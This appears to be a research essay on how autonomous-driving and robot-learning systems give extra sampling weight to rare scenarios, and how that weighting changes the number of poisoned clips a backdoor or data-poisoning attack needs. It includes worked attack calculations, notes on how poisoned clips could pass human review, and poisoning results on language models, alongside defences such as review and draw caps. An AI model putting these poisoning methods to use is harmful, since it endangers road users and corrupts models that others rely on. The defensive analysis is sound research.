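*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, finds rare events in its driving logs. The researchers sorted the logs into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, special vehicles and debris. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, road layout and movements in the logs. The researchers found candidates using rules based on these labels, with help from AI models that interpret images and text. People then reviewed the candidates.

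In a test on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.11%. Reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.032% of the total, which the paper rounds down to "less than 0.03%". This combines every category, so any single kind of event, such as furniture lying in the road, is rarer still. For all the categories together to fill 10% of training, a developer would have to give them a weight of about 300.

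According to *M4World* (2026), engineers usually define rare cases one at a time because each comes with a specific failure to fix and real recordings are expensive. In its example, researchers used only a few real clips to adapt a video generator to trucks hauling trees, then added the generated clips to a detector's training data. The detector found substantially more of these trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes. A few recordings can therefore gain influence through synthetic clips modeled on them, as well as through repeated sampling. *OpenLongTail* (2026) also adds real and synthetic recordings of rare events when fine-tuning a driving model.

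### Giving corrections half the weight

Supervised robots produce their own pool of rare scenarios, the moments when an operator takes over. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system built around these moments. It sorts data into the original human demonstrations, the operator's interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention, and all other robot actions. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the robot's mistake.

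Sirius gives interventions half of the total training weight and gives the actions just before them none. Demonstrations get weight equal to their share of the data, and the other robot actions get the rest. The example below shows the weights for hypothetical shares of the data.

| Category | Share of data | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 5% | 50% | 10 |
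| Robot actions just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |

Sirius applies these weights to the errors and does not change how often each sample is drawn. The weight on each intervention changes as the robot improves. If interventions fell from 5% of the data to 1%, their weight would rise from 10 to 50, because they would still get half of the total weight.

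Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. When they varied the share given to interventions, success was highest with a share of 50%. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves the training data too uniform. They tested each task with only one operator, so the best share might differ for people who intervene earlier or more often.

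Deleting ordinary recordings also raises the share of rare ones. Liu and colleagues capped storage at 500 runs and discarded those with the fewest interventions first. A robot trained on the remaining runs did at least as well as one trained on all of them, which numbered more than 3,000 for one task.

*DexHiL* (2026) applies category weights like those of Sirius to a vision-language-action model for dexterous manipulation. If an operator intervened during a task, it keeps only the recording from the last intervention to the end. *RaC* (2025) changes what operators record, so that frames of the robot recovering from a bad position make up a third to a half of the intervention data, compared with 9% to 25% in conventional intervention data.

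In *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence labels training data instead of sampling some of it more often. During training, a short text marks each action as positive or negative. A second model, which predicts how long the robot will take to finish, determines most of these labels, but human corrections are always labelled positive. According to the paper, this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, though even experts vary in quality. The developers then run the robot with the positive label, which makes it favour actions like those in the corrections. The full method more than doubled hourly completions on two of the harder tasks and roughly halved failures. Corrections were only one part of the method, and the researchers improved one laundry-folding policy without them.

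### Scoring clips by difficulty

Categories cover only the situations that developers have thought of. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, had a model predict how difficult each Waymo clip was. Their method works in four steps:

1. Engineers replay recorded clips in simulation, with driving software that is still under development controlling the car.
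2. A difficulty model learns from 5,600 clips that led to a collision or near-miss and 80,000 that did not.
3. The difficulty model scores more than 5 million ten-second clips, taken from over 14,000 hours of driving.
4. The developer sorts the clips by score into ten groups of equal size and draws from each group at a chosen rate.

The researchers compared equal sampling with three methods that favour difficult clips. The rates below are for ordinary driving, and failures include collisions and leaving the road or the route.

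| Sampling | Draws from the hardest tenth | Clips with a collision | Clips with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, all data | 10% | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Weighted by range of scores | about 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% |
| Gradual shift to harder clips | 10%, rising to about 35% | 1.25% | 2.92% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% |

The second strategy produces the 57% because it weights each group by the range of scores it covers. Few clips had high scores, so the hardest tenth covered more than half of the range. Each clip in that group appeared in training about 30 times as often as a clip in the easiest group.

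The 15% reduction in collisions that the paper highlights matches the result for the gradual schedule. The three weighted models trained on a tenth of the data, but that probably doesn't explain their advantage, since a model trained on a random tenth did about as well as one trained on everything. The three weighted models' collision rates are too close to show which strategy is safest.

Too much weight on difficult clips made the model worse at easy ones. The two strategies that put the most weight on the hardest tenth did no better than equal sampling on easy clips, and they had particular trouble staying on the road and the route. A follow-up from Waymo, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), compared training on all the data, the hardest 10% and the hardest 1%. Every method tested did best with the hardest 10%, while plain imitation did significantly worse with the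 hardest 1%. The paper also reports 38% fewer failures on the most difficult clips, but that gain came from adding rewards for safe driving to imitation, so it doesn't measure the effect of choosing harder clips.

### Weights that follow the model's failures

The difficulty scores stayed fixed while the driving model trained. Bronstein and colleagues also experimented with weights that changed in response to its errors. At regular intervals, they measured the average error L in each group of clips and set the group's sampling rate in proportion to

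exp(γ × L)

where γ controls how strongly the error affects sampling. With γ = 1, a group whose error is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times as many draws.

They then corrected for the extra draws by scaling down the error counted on each one. If a group holds 10% of the data and gets 40% of the draws, a full correction multiplies each error by 0.25, and the group's average effect on training is the same as before. A partial correction keeps some of the extra weight. The number of times a clip is drawn therefore doesn't by itself show how much influence it has.

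*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) uses a similar loop in simulation. It tests the current driving model on a random batch of scenarios, then trains a predictor on which ones ended in accidents. The predictions for the whole scenario library become the sampling weights for the next round of training.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) brings this approach to as many as 96 physical robots. When a robot fails, software takes up to three seconds of its recording from shortly before the end. It searches the fleet's successful runs for similar camera images and joint positions, and typically selects the ten closest matches. Training then draws short sequences of actions from successful runs in proportion to a priority w, which changes after each search:

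new w = ρ × old w + overlap

The overlap is 1 if the sequence lies entirely inside a matched stretch and 0 if it lies outside. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old priorities fade. If ρ were 0.9, a sequence that matched every failure would approach a priority of 10.

Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The weights account for only part of that gain, because the fleet's new runs also contributed. People still label each run as a success or failure, but no one chooses which recordings get priority.

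### Half of every batch

Developers can also reserve part of each training batch for a small, trusted dataset. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduced RLPD, a method for models that learn by trial and error. Half of every batch comes from data that existed before training and half from the model's own attempts. *SERL* (2024) included this sampling rule in a software package for robots.

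*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that adds human corrections to a robot's training data. One store starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a second holds the robot's practice. When an operator takes over, the system saves the correction in both.

This gives human data a weight that grows as the robot practises. Suppose the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second holds 30,000. Each store supplies half the batch, so training draws each step in the first store ten times as often as each step in the second. A correction is in both stores, so training draws it 11 times as often as an ordinary practice step. Earlier in training, when each store held 3,000 steps, it would have drawn the correction only twice as often.

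HIL-SERL succeeded every time on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation learning from the same amount of human data. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. The two learning methods differ entirely, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether half is the right share. The RLPD paper tested other proportions and found little difference. Taking only 25% of the batch from earlier data helped slightly on one simulated walking task but made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with infrequent rewards.

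*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that the fixed split does not account for how useful each example is to the current model, and replaces random draws with automatic selection. The fixed split is still used, however. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds on the HIL-SERL training system and uses 20 demonstrations per task.

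### Weighting whole datasets

General-purpose robot models train on many datasets at once, and the largest can crowd out the rest. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) groups its data by task and robot and weights each group by

n^0.43

where n is the number of samples in the group. An exponent of 1 would sample groups in proportion to their size, and an exponent of 0 would give them all the same share.

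If one group has 1,000,000 samples and another has 10,000, the larger group has 100 times as many samples but gets only about 7 times the weight. The smaller group's share of training rises from 1% to about 12%, and training draws each of its samples about 14 times as often as one from the larger group. Open-source datasets made up 9.1% of the π0 training mixture. The published results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the exponent.

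Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, set the weights automatically. They first train a reference model on all the datasets in proportion to size. They then train a second model, repeatedly shifting weight towards the datasets where its error most exceeds the reference model's, since it still has room to improve on those. They train the final model using the average weights from this second stage.

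The program's choices differed greatly from those of human experts. These are four of the 11 datasets in its largest test.

| Dataset | In proportion to size | Chosen by experts | Chosen by Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Cable Routing | 0.43% | 1.56% | 0.20% |

On real robots, the Re-Mix weights outperformed the experts' weights by 32% and sampling by size by 38%. These appear to be percentage-point differences, since the experts' weights outperformed sampling by size by 6%, which is the difference between the two figures. On a second collection, the choice of weights made no notable difference when the model trained on all the data.

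Hejna and colleagues think the Toto dataset gained so much weight because its movements are unusually varied and hard to fit. They warn that extra weight on such datasets isn't necessarily desirable. In a small test of the basic technique, they replaced the actions in some recordings with random noise, from which a model can learn nothing useful. The noise received 94% of the weight when it was on a larger scale than the real actions, and 16% when the researchers matched the scales.

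*ProMix* (2026) confirms that these methods need safeguards. Without a reference model, the weights shifted towards the datasets with the highest error, which are typically the noisiest. Without a penalty on uneven weights, they concentrated on a single dataset within about 25,000 training iterations. With both safeguards, the average success rate was 76.2%, compared with 74.8% for Re-Mix and 68.4% for equal weights. Re-Mix's advantage over a simple mixture was thus only about 6 points in this test, compared with 38 in the original paper, although the two studies used different data and tasks.

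### When a recording can change its own weight

Most of these methods combine human choices with automatic ones. Sirius, for example, always gives interventions half the total weight, but the robot's behaviour affects which recordings count as interventions.

| Method | What sets the weight | How altered data could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mined categories, as in Xu and colleagues | A developer's choice for each category | By matching a category's rules and passing human review |
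| *π0* | Number of samples for each task and robot | By changing the size of a group |
| HIL-SERL | A fixed half of each batch | By entering the store of demonstrations and corrections |
| Sirius | A fixed half for interventions | By making an operator take over |
| Difficulty scores | A model's prediction of collisions | By looking more dangerous to that model |
| Fleet priorities | Similarity to recent failures | By resembling situations in which robots fail |
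| Re-Mix | Error compared with a reference model | By making a dataset harder to fit |

The first three rows depend on categories that people define, so the model's errors can't change the weights. The others depend partly on how a model or robot performs. Difficulty scores fall in between, because they are automatic but don't change as the new model trains. They also depend partly on the recording car's path, so altering the path in a clip could change its score.

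Developers can combine these methods, which multiplies the weights. If a clip is drawn 6 times as often as usual within its dataset, and the dataset has a weight of 10, the clip is drawn 60 times as often as it would be under equal sampling.

Companies keep most of their production sampling weights private. Bronstein and colleagues published the weights for an experimental driving model, and Xu and colleagues published how much driving their search kept. Neither figure shows how heavily Waymo weights rare events when it trains the software in its cars. The π0 exponent is from a 2024 model, and a company can change it with every new version. To work out how many exposures one recording gets, an outsider would need to know the size of its pool, the weight on that pool and the total number of draws.

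## What does extra weight do to the number of poisoned samples needed?

When a developer gives a rare-scenario pool extra weight, the model trains on each poisoned clip in it more often. The attack may then need fewer clips, depending on how much the model learns from repeats and whether clean clips in the pool conflict with the poisoned ones. No published experiment has varied a rare pool's weight while holding its number of poisoned samples fixed. The calculations in this section therefore use hypothetical numbers, and the experiments come from related problems.

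### Exposures from a weighted pool

Suppose a developer has N clips, of which R belong to the rare-scenario pool, and k of those R clips are poisoned. Training makes T draws in total and takes a fraction s of them from the pool. On average it draws each clip in the pool T × s/R times, so the poisoned clips produce

exposures = T × s × k/R

With equal sampling they would produce T × k/N. Dividing one by the other gives the attacker's gain, which equals the weight on the pool:

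gain = s × N/R

In a hypothetical dataset of N = 10 million clips, a weighted pool of R = 10,000 clips receives s = 10% of the training draws and contains k = 20 poisoned clips. With 10 million draws, weighting gives 2,000 poisoned exposures, 100 times as many as the 20 from equal sampling.

Now let the dataset grow tenfold, and let the number of draws grow with it.

| | Clips in the pool | Exposures, equal sampling | Exposures, weighted pool | Local share |
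|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Ten times the data, pool grows too | 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Ten times the data, pool stays the same | 10,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.2% |

In the bottom row, a company keeps recording uneventful driving but finds no new floods. To keep floods at 10% of training, it has to draw each flood clip 1,000 times, including the poisoned ones, so in this case extra data makes the attack easier. If the company kept training at 10 million draws, exposures in the last two rows would be a tenth as high.

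In the toy model of an invented trigger, about 120 exposures were enough to plant a backdoor. That takes about 120 poisoned clips if training samples all clips equally and makes one pass through the data. With a gain of 100, each poisoned clip is shown 100 times, so two clips are enough, provided that the hundredth showing affects the model as much as the first.

### Which attacks the weight helps

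Weighting the whole pool multiplies clean and poisoned exposures by the same factor. In the starting case, 20 of the pool's 10,000 clips are poisoned, so 0.2% of the pool's exposures are poisoned whatever its weight. This fixed share matters little for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data, because no clean clip contradicts the backdoor. Extra weight helps much less if the attacker wants the wrong response to every flooded road, because the model also sees the 9,980 clean clips, which teach the correct response, 100 times as often.

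Automatic weights can separate the two kinds of clip. If a program draws each poisoned clip w times as often as each clean clip in the pool, the poisoned part of the pool's exposures becomes

w × k/(w × k + R − k)

With w = 10, the poisoned clips get about 2% of the pool's exposures instead of 0.2%, or about 19,600 instead of 2,000. For them to get half, the program would have to weight them by a factor of 499.

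| Attacker's goal | Extra weight on the whole pool | Automatic weights that favour the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger absent from clean data | Helps, through more exposures | Helps further |
| Wrong response to the rare situation itself | Helps little, because clean clips gain equally | Helps, because clean clips lose ground |
| Preference that clean data rarely contradict | Helps until the shift levels off | Helps further |
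| Damage to the whole model | Helps, because poison fills more of all training | Helps further |

Damage to the whole model depends on the poisoned share of all draws, which the extra weight raises from 0.0002% to 0.02% in the starting case. Under Halder and colleagues' power law, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, this 100-fold increase would multiply the damage by 10 to 100, though the damage might still be too small to notice.

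Weighting the whole pool can also give the poisoned response a majority of the trigger's exposures when the trigger appears in clean clips outside the pool. Suppose the 20 poisoned flood clips show a person with an umbrella, and the only clean clips with an umbrella are 1,980 recordings of ordinary streets. Poisoned clips are 1% of the umbrella clips. After weighting, training draws the poisoned clips 2,000 times and the clean ones about 1,780 times, so 53% of umbrella exposures carry the poisoned response. A developer who checked the local share in the unweighted dataset would miss this.

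### Twenty clips a hundred times, or 2,000 clips once

Repeating 20 clips shows the model the same 20 roads in the same light and traffic, so it may learn to recognise those clips without learning the attacker's rule. In Kaneko's experiment with a trigger based on a secret sum, the models fitted most of their poisoned samples but did no better than chance on new ones.

If each repeat of a clip teaches the model 10% less than the showing before it, the total effect of one clip is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times that of its first showing, however often training repeats it. Twenty clips shown 100 times each would have the effect of about 200 first showings, and showing them 1,000 times each would add almost nothing. Repetition would therefore multiply the attacker's effect by about 10, while the exposure formula gives 100 or 1,000. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true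 rate of decline for driving or robot clips.

Theory gives some reason to expect that a single rare clip can affect what a model learns. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise the labels of rare, atypical examples to get close to the best achievable accuracy, because real datasets contain many situations with very few examples each. Roughly, a model has memorised an example if it gives the recorded label after training on it and probably would not have otherwise. A driving model that learns a one-off situation from a single unaltered clip could also learn the wrong response from a single altered one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a related proof for examples that are alone in their subgroup, but notes that it is unclear how far such settings resemble typical datasets.

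Graf and colleagues, with 40 short texts, and Carlini and Terzis, with three poisoned samples, show that repeating a few samples many times can be enough for simple goals. Neither study compared repeated exposures with an equal number of exposures to distinct samples, and Souly and colleagues don't report such a comparison either.

*Homeopathic Learning* reports a direct test in which extra exposures had no effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as they used for their largest mixture, which had 105,000 examples. The model saw each poisoned example about 21 times as often as usual but still never answered in German. It needed clean examples without the trigger, which this run lacked and a rare-scenario pool would normally supply.

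Too much poison also weakened that attack. In a training set held at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the set was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. An automatic weight that left the clean clips with little influence could therefore weaken an attack of this type, although the experiment varied the number of poisoned examples rather than their weights.

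In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers taught Gemma-3-4b-it outdated bird names alongside current ones, then measured how often it wrote like someone from the 19th century when the trigger was present. The rate was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 100. The total number of examples and training steps was the same in both cases. But the number of distinct poisoned examples and the number of times the model saw a poisoned example both fell sixfold, so either could explain the drop. To tell which, the researchers would have had to show the 100 examples six times as often.

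The 600 examples drew on only 208 bird names, each paired with differently worded requests, so the poison did not need 600 different answers. Developers vary images in a similar way when they crop, brighten or mirror them during training. If a model sees a slightly different version of a poisoned clip each time, later showings should teach it more than exact repeats would. Synthetic variants could differ even more, because a generator might place the altered driving in new weather or on a new street. The local share stays the same if the developer makes the same number of variants of every clip in the pool, but it rises if the developer makes them only from a few clips that look especially valuable and those are the poisoned ones.

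The timing of the exposures probably favours the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that poison is less efficient when it is densely packed into batches, but sampling from a weighted pool spreads the repeats out. With batches of 1,024 clips, the 2,000 exposures in the starting case would fall in about 1,800 different batches.

An experiment that needs fairly little compute could settle most of this. Researchers would train one model on 20 poisoned clips drawn 100 times each and another on 2,000 distinct poisoned clips drawn once each, with the same clean exposures in both. The ratio of the two effects would show how much to discount the exposure formula.

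### Attacks on small groups

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who wants a classifier to fail on one natural group of inputs without using a trigger. They sorted each dataset into groups of similar examples, then added mislabelled examples resembling one group. They added half, one or two times as many poisoned examples as the group had clean ones, so poison made up 33%, 50% or 67% of the enlarged group.

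The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack cost, averaged over the five worst-hit groups in each dataset.

| Data | Average group size | Local share 33% | Local share 50% | Local share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 181 | 29 | 62 | 63 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 38 | 24 | 39 | 43 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 136 | 4 | 13 | 30 |

For the photographs, most of the damage had occurred by the time the local share of poison reached 50%, the point at which the toy model predicts that a classifier will switch. Matching a group of 38 faces took about 38 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the 7,000 in the whole dataset. But these results are for the groups that suffered most, and no group in any dataset lost all of its accuracy, even when poison outnumbered clean examples two to one. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*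 (2023) used stronger attacks and still found that groups differed widely in how easily they could be poisoned.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit for learners that decide each group separately. If a dataset of n examples contains k groups, some attack with at most n/k poisoned samples will change such a learner's result more often than not. With 10 million clips and 1,000 kinds of situation, such an attack needs at most 10,000 poisoned clips, and far fewer if one group is tiny. Giving a whole group extra weight would not change the proportion of poisoned samples in it, so by this reasoning the attacker would need as many samples as before.

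A small group does not always make the attack easier at a given local share. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) attacked image classes of different sizes by altering some of their pictures without changing the labels. It poisoned 10%, which must mean 10% of the class, since the smallest class had only 150 pictures. When it chose the pictures at random, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Images in the class | Poisoned images (10%) | Attack success |
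|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48% |
| 900 | 90 | 44% |
| 300 | 30 | 2% |
| 150 | 15 | 16% |

The local share was the same in every row, yet the two larger classes were much easier to attack. Fifteen or 30 images were probably too few to teach this backdoor reliably. In a small pool, an attacker needs few samples to reach a high local share, but the attack may still require some minimum number of distinct samples or exposures. Extra weight would help the attacker reach a minimum number of exposures, but not a minimum number of distinct samples.

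### Unbalanced data and rebalancing

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested how class imbalance affects a backdoor attack. Using pictures of handwritten digits, they shrank nine of the ten classes, then added a trigger to a few images from those nine and relabelled them as the large class. With the number of poisoned images fixed at 18, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, reaching a success rate above 95% when the large class was 200 times the size of each of the others.

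Shrinking the classes also removed clean data. The full dataset has 60,000 images, but at a ratio of 200 only about 6,300 remain, with about 270 of them in the nine small classes. The same 18 images therefore went from 0.03% to 0.3% of the dataset, and from 0.03% to about 7% of the images in those classes.

Lin and colleagues also compared the balanced and unbalanced datasets at an equal poison share of 0.3%, and the unbalanced one was still easier to attack. By the same arithmetic, the balanced dataset had about 180 poisoned images, ten times as many as the unbalanced one, and ten times the exposures. Neither the count, the overall share nor the number of exposures can explain that result. The local share among the small classes can, since it was about twenty times as high in the unbalanced data. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model trained on unbalanced data already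 tends to predict the large class, which was also the attacker's chosen answer.

*RPP* also tested a correction for imbalance that adjusts the model's scores during training so that common classes don't dominate. On small photographs, it cut the attack's success from 99.7% to 94.3% at an imbalance ratio of 200 and made almost no difference at a ratio of 10. The correction worked slightly against the attacker here because the poisoned images carried the label of the common class.

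For a driving dataset, the effect would depend on how the developer weights the clips. An altered flood clip shows the car continuing at speed, which is the common response. If the developer weights clips by scene, the altered clip counts as a flood and gets the full weight. If the developer weights them by what the driver did, it counts as ordinary driving and gets less weight than an unaltered clip of a driver braking.

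Imbalance can make other attacks harder. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points out that an attacker who picks images at random from an unbalanced dataset gets very few from the rare classes, so the model is harder to fool on those classes. That attacker controls the whole training process, which is a different situation from that of an outsider who can get a few clips into the rare pool.

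### Training that gives groups equal importance

The closest experiment to a weighted pool comes from research on fairness. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on classifiers required to have equal error rates for two groups of people, such as men and women. When one group is much smaller, this requirement gives each of its examples more influence, much as a weight on a rare pool does.

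The same amount of poison reduced accuracy far more in classifiers required to have similar error rates across groups than in ordinary classifiers. Stricter requirements led to more damage, and the damage was greatest when the error rates had to be exactly equal. The attack caused extra damage even when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled examples to add. Its poison was in the smallest group, among examples with that group's rarest label. Equalising the error rates then lowered the classifier's accuracy on the large group.

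This is indirect evidence that giving a small group extra influence makes poison placed there more harmful. The attacker knew the clean training data and wanted to reduce overall accuracy. The fairness requirement also acts on error rates, while a pool weight changes how often samples are drawn from the pool. A developer who fixes a pool at 10% of training limits how much of the training it can affect, but a strict fairness requirement has no such limit.

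### Weights that follow errors

Some methods give more weight to whatever the model currently gets wrong, which can favour poison that clean data contradict. The toy model with k poisoned and m clean examples of the same scene shows by how much. If the model gives the poisoned response with probability p, its error is 1 − p on a poisoned example and p on a clean one. Suppose training draws each example in proportion to its error raised to a power a. The two sides then balance when

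k × (1 − p)^(1 + a) = m × p^(1 + a)

which gives

p/(1 − p) = (k/m)^(1/(1 + a))

With a = 0, every example has the same weight and p is the local share. For 20 poisoned and 9,980 clean clips:

| Power a | Probability of the poisoned response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 17% |

With a = 1, the 20 clips have the same effect as about 450 would under equal weights. The poisoned clips gain influence because the model continues to predict them poorly, while the clean clips lose weight as the model learns to predict them well. No matter how high the power is, p stays below 50% as long as clean clips outnumber poisoned ones, so a model that always picks the most likely response would still brake.

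If the trigger is invented, however, nothing in the training data contradicts it, so the model's error on the poisoned clips shrinks as it learns the backdoor, and the extra weight disappears. Error-based weights would therefore speed up only the early part of such an attack.

*Prioritized replay* is the best-known method of this kind in reinforcement learning. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (2020) describes it, training draws stored experiences more often when the model's prediction of future reward was further off. One setting controls how strongly the error affects the draws, and a small constant gives experiences with almost no error some chance of being drawn. A second setting corrects for the extra draws, much as Bronstein and colleagues did with driving clips. With this correction at full strength, the model sees the attacker's samples more often, but they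 have no more total influence.

*CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on models that learn from recorded actions and rewards, uses the same prediction error as a measure of how much an experience influences training. This fits the idea that high-error samples matter more, but the attack does not test prioritized replay. Testing that would require training on the same poisoned samples with and without priorities, and with the correction at several strengths.

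Researchers have come closer to such an experiment with distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well even if the mix of situations changes. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that the method gives hard examples more weight, and that outliers often make its results poor and unstable. *DORO* (2021) traced the instability to outliers. Removing the 200 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst made the method accurate and stable, and adding new outliers brought the problem back. In one test, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, a much larger share than any attacker discussed here would plant in a fleet's data. The result therefore shows that the method is sensitive to bad data, but not that a handful of poisoned samples would be enough.

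Deleting the hardest examples is a problem for a developer who cares about rare situations. The survey *SoK* (2023) explains that Feldman's argument implies a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable, during training, from a useful example of a rare group. A program that gives extra weight to surprising clips will therefore give it to some poison, but deleting those clips would also remove some of the flood clips.

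### More people look at rare clips

Rare pools are small enough to check by hand, which may help the defender more than the extra weight helps the attacker. At one minute per clip, reviewers could watch the pool of 10,000 clips in about 170 hours, but they would need about 170,000 hours to watch all 10 million. If they spent 170 hours on clips chosen at random from the whole dataset, they would most likely see none of the 20 poisoned ones.

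Reviewers have to be very good to cancel the weight completely. If they catch a fraction d of the poisoned clips, the attacker keeps (1 − d) × k clips, each with the full gain. Catching 90% leaves two clips and 200 exposures, still ten times as many as all 20 would have had with equal sampling and no review. Break-even comes at

d = 1 − 1/gain

or 99% for a gain of 100. But if repeats lose value at the rate assumed earlier, the real gain is about 10 and catching 90% is enough. Review also reduces the number of distinct poisoned clips, and two may be too few for any attack that needs variety.

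How many poisoned clips reviewers catch depends on what they check. Waymo's reviewers judged whether a candidate clip belonged in a rare category, so a poisoned flood clip could pass because it does show a flood. In the billboard experiment by Patel and colleagues, honest annotators labelled every traffic light correctly and the poison still worked. Reviewers would be more likely to catch the altered flood clips if they compared the driver's response with a safe one.

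Jagielski and colleagues see human judgement as a possible way around their impossibility proof, which covers only automatic defences. They suggest keeping a varied, carefully annotated test set that would reveal a sudden failure on one group. To build it, the developer has to know in advance which groups an attacker might choose. Rare-scenario categories already list such groups, at least for situations someone has thought to name.

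Automatic filters are a weaker substitute, because several fail on this type of data. Lin and colleagues tested a filter that looks for clusters in the model's internal activity. It caught 97.8% of poisoned images in a balanced dataset but none at an imbalance ratio of 200. Their own filter's detection rate fell from 98.5% to 83.3%, while its false alarms rose from 5.9% to 14.3% of clean images. At its rates for the imbalanced dataset, their filter would flag about 1,440 of the 10,000 clips in the pool, about 17 of them poisoned. People could watch the flagged clips in about a day of total viewing time.

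The voting defence also became weaker on imbalanced data. With nine changed labels, Lin and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer for 56% of test images when the data were balanced and 15% at a ratio of 200. Each part of the data contains few examples of a rare class, so the model trained on that part has little chance to learn it.

### Capping the weight

A cap on how often training may draw any one clip puts a ceiling on the attacker's exposures. If the cap is c draws, k poisoned clips can't produce more than k × c. In the starting case, the effects would be:

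| Most draws per clip | Poisoned exposures | Pool's share of training |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2,000 | 10% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% |

The cap limits clean flood clips as much as poisoned ones. With a cap of 10 showings per clip, the developer would need 100,000 distinct flood clips to bring floods back to 10% of training. The cap may do less harm than this suggests if repeats lose value. If each showing is worth 10% less than the one before, 10 showings provide about 65% of the training value a clip could ever provide, and 50 provide more than 99%. The same percentages apply to the poisoned clips, so a loose cap that preserves most of the value of clean clips also gives little protection against poisoning.

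A cap is more useful when the dataset grows. If the dataset grows tenfold and the pool stays the same size, poisoned exposures rise to 20,000 without a cap but stay at 200 with a cap of 10.

A cap on how often training draws each sample is most useful against automatic weights, because it then affects mainly the poisoned samples. In the earlier example, in which a program favoured poisoned clips by a factor of 10, training drew each poisoned clip about 980 times and each clean clip about 98 times. A cap of 100 would leave most clean clips unaffected and cut the poisoned exposures from about 19,600 to 2,000. Most of the clean clips that lost weight would be the unusually difficult ones, which the program was meant to find.

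The developer could also limit the draws from each source, such as a car, a contributor or a labelling firm. The pool gets a million draws in the starting case, so a limit of 0.1% per source would cut the exposures from one contributor's 20 poisoned clips from 2,000 to 1,000. The limit would do nothing if the 20 clips came from 20 contributors, since each contributor would account for only 100 draws. It would also reduce the draws of genuine clips from a car that works in a town where the river often floods.

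When poison is placed beside a road, the natural source to cap is the location, because many cars unconnected to the attacker may record the same altered scene. The cap also has to apply to the final number of draws, after the developer has multiplied the weights on a clip, its category and its dataset. Synthetic clips should count towards the limit of the recording they came from. Otherwise, one poisoned clip with 50 variants would get 51 separate limits.
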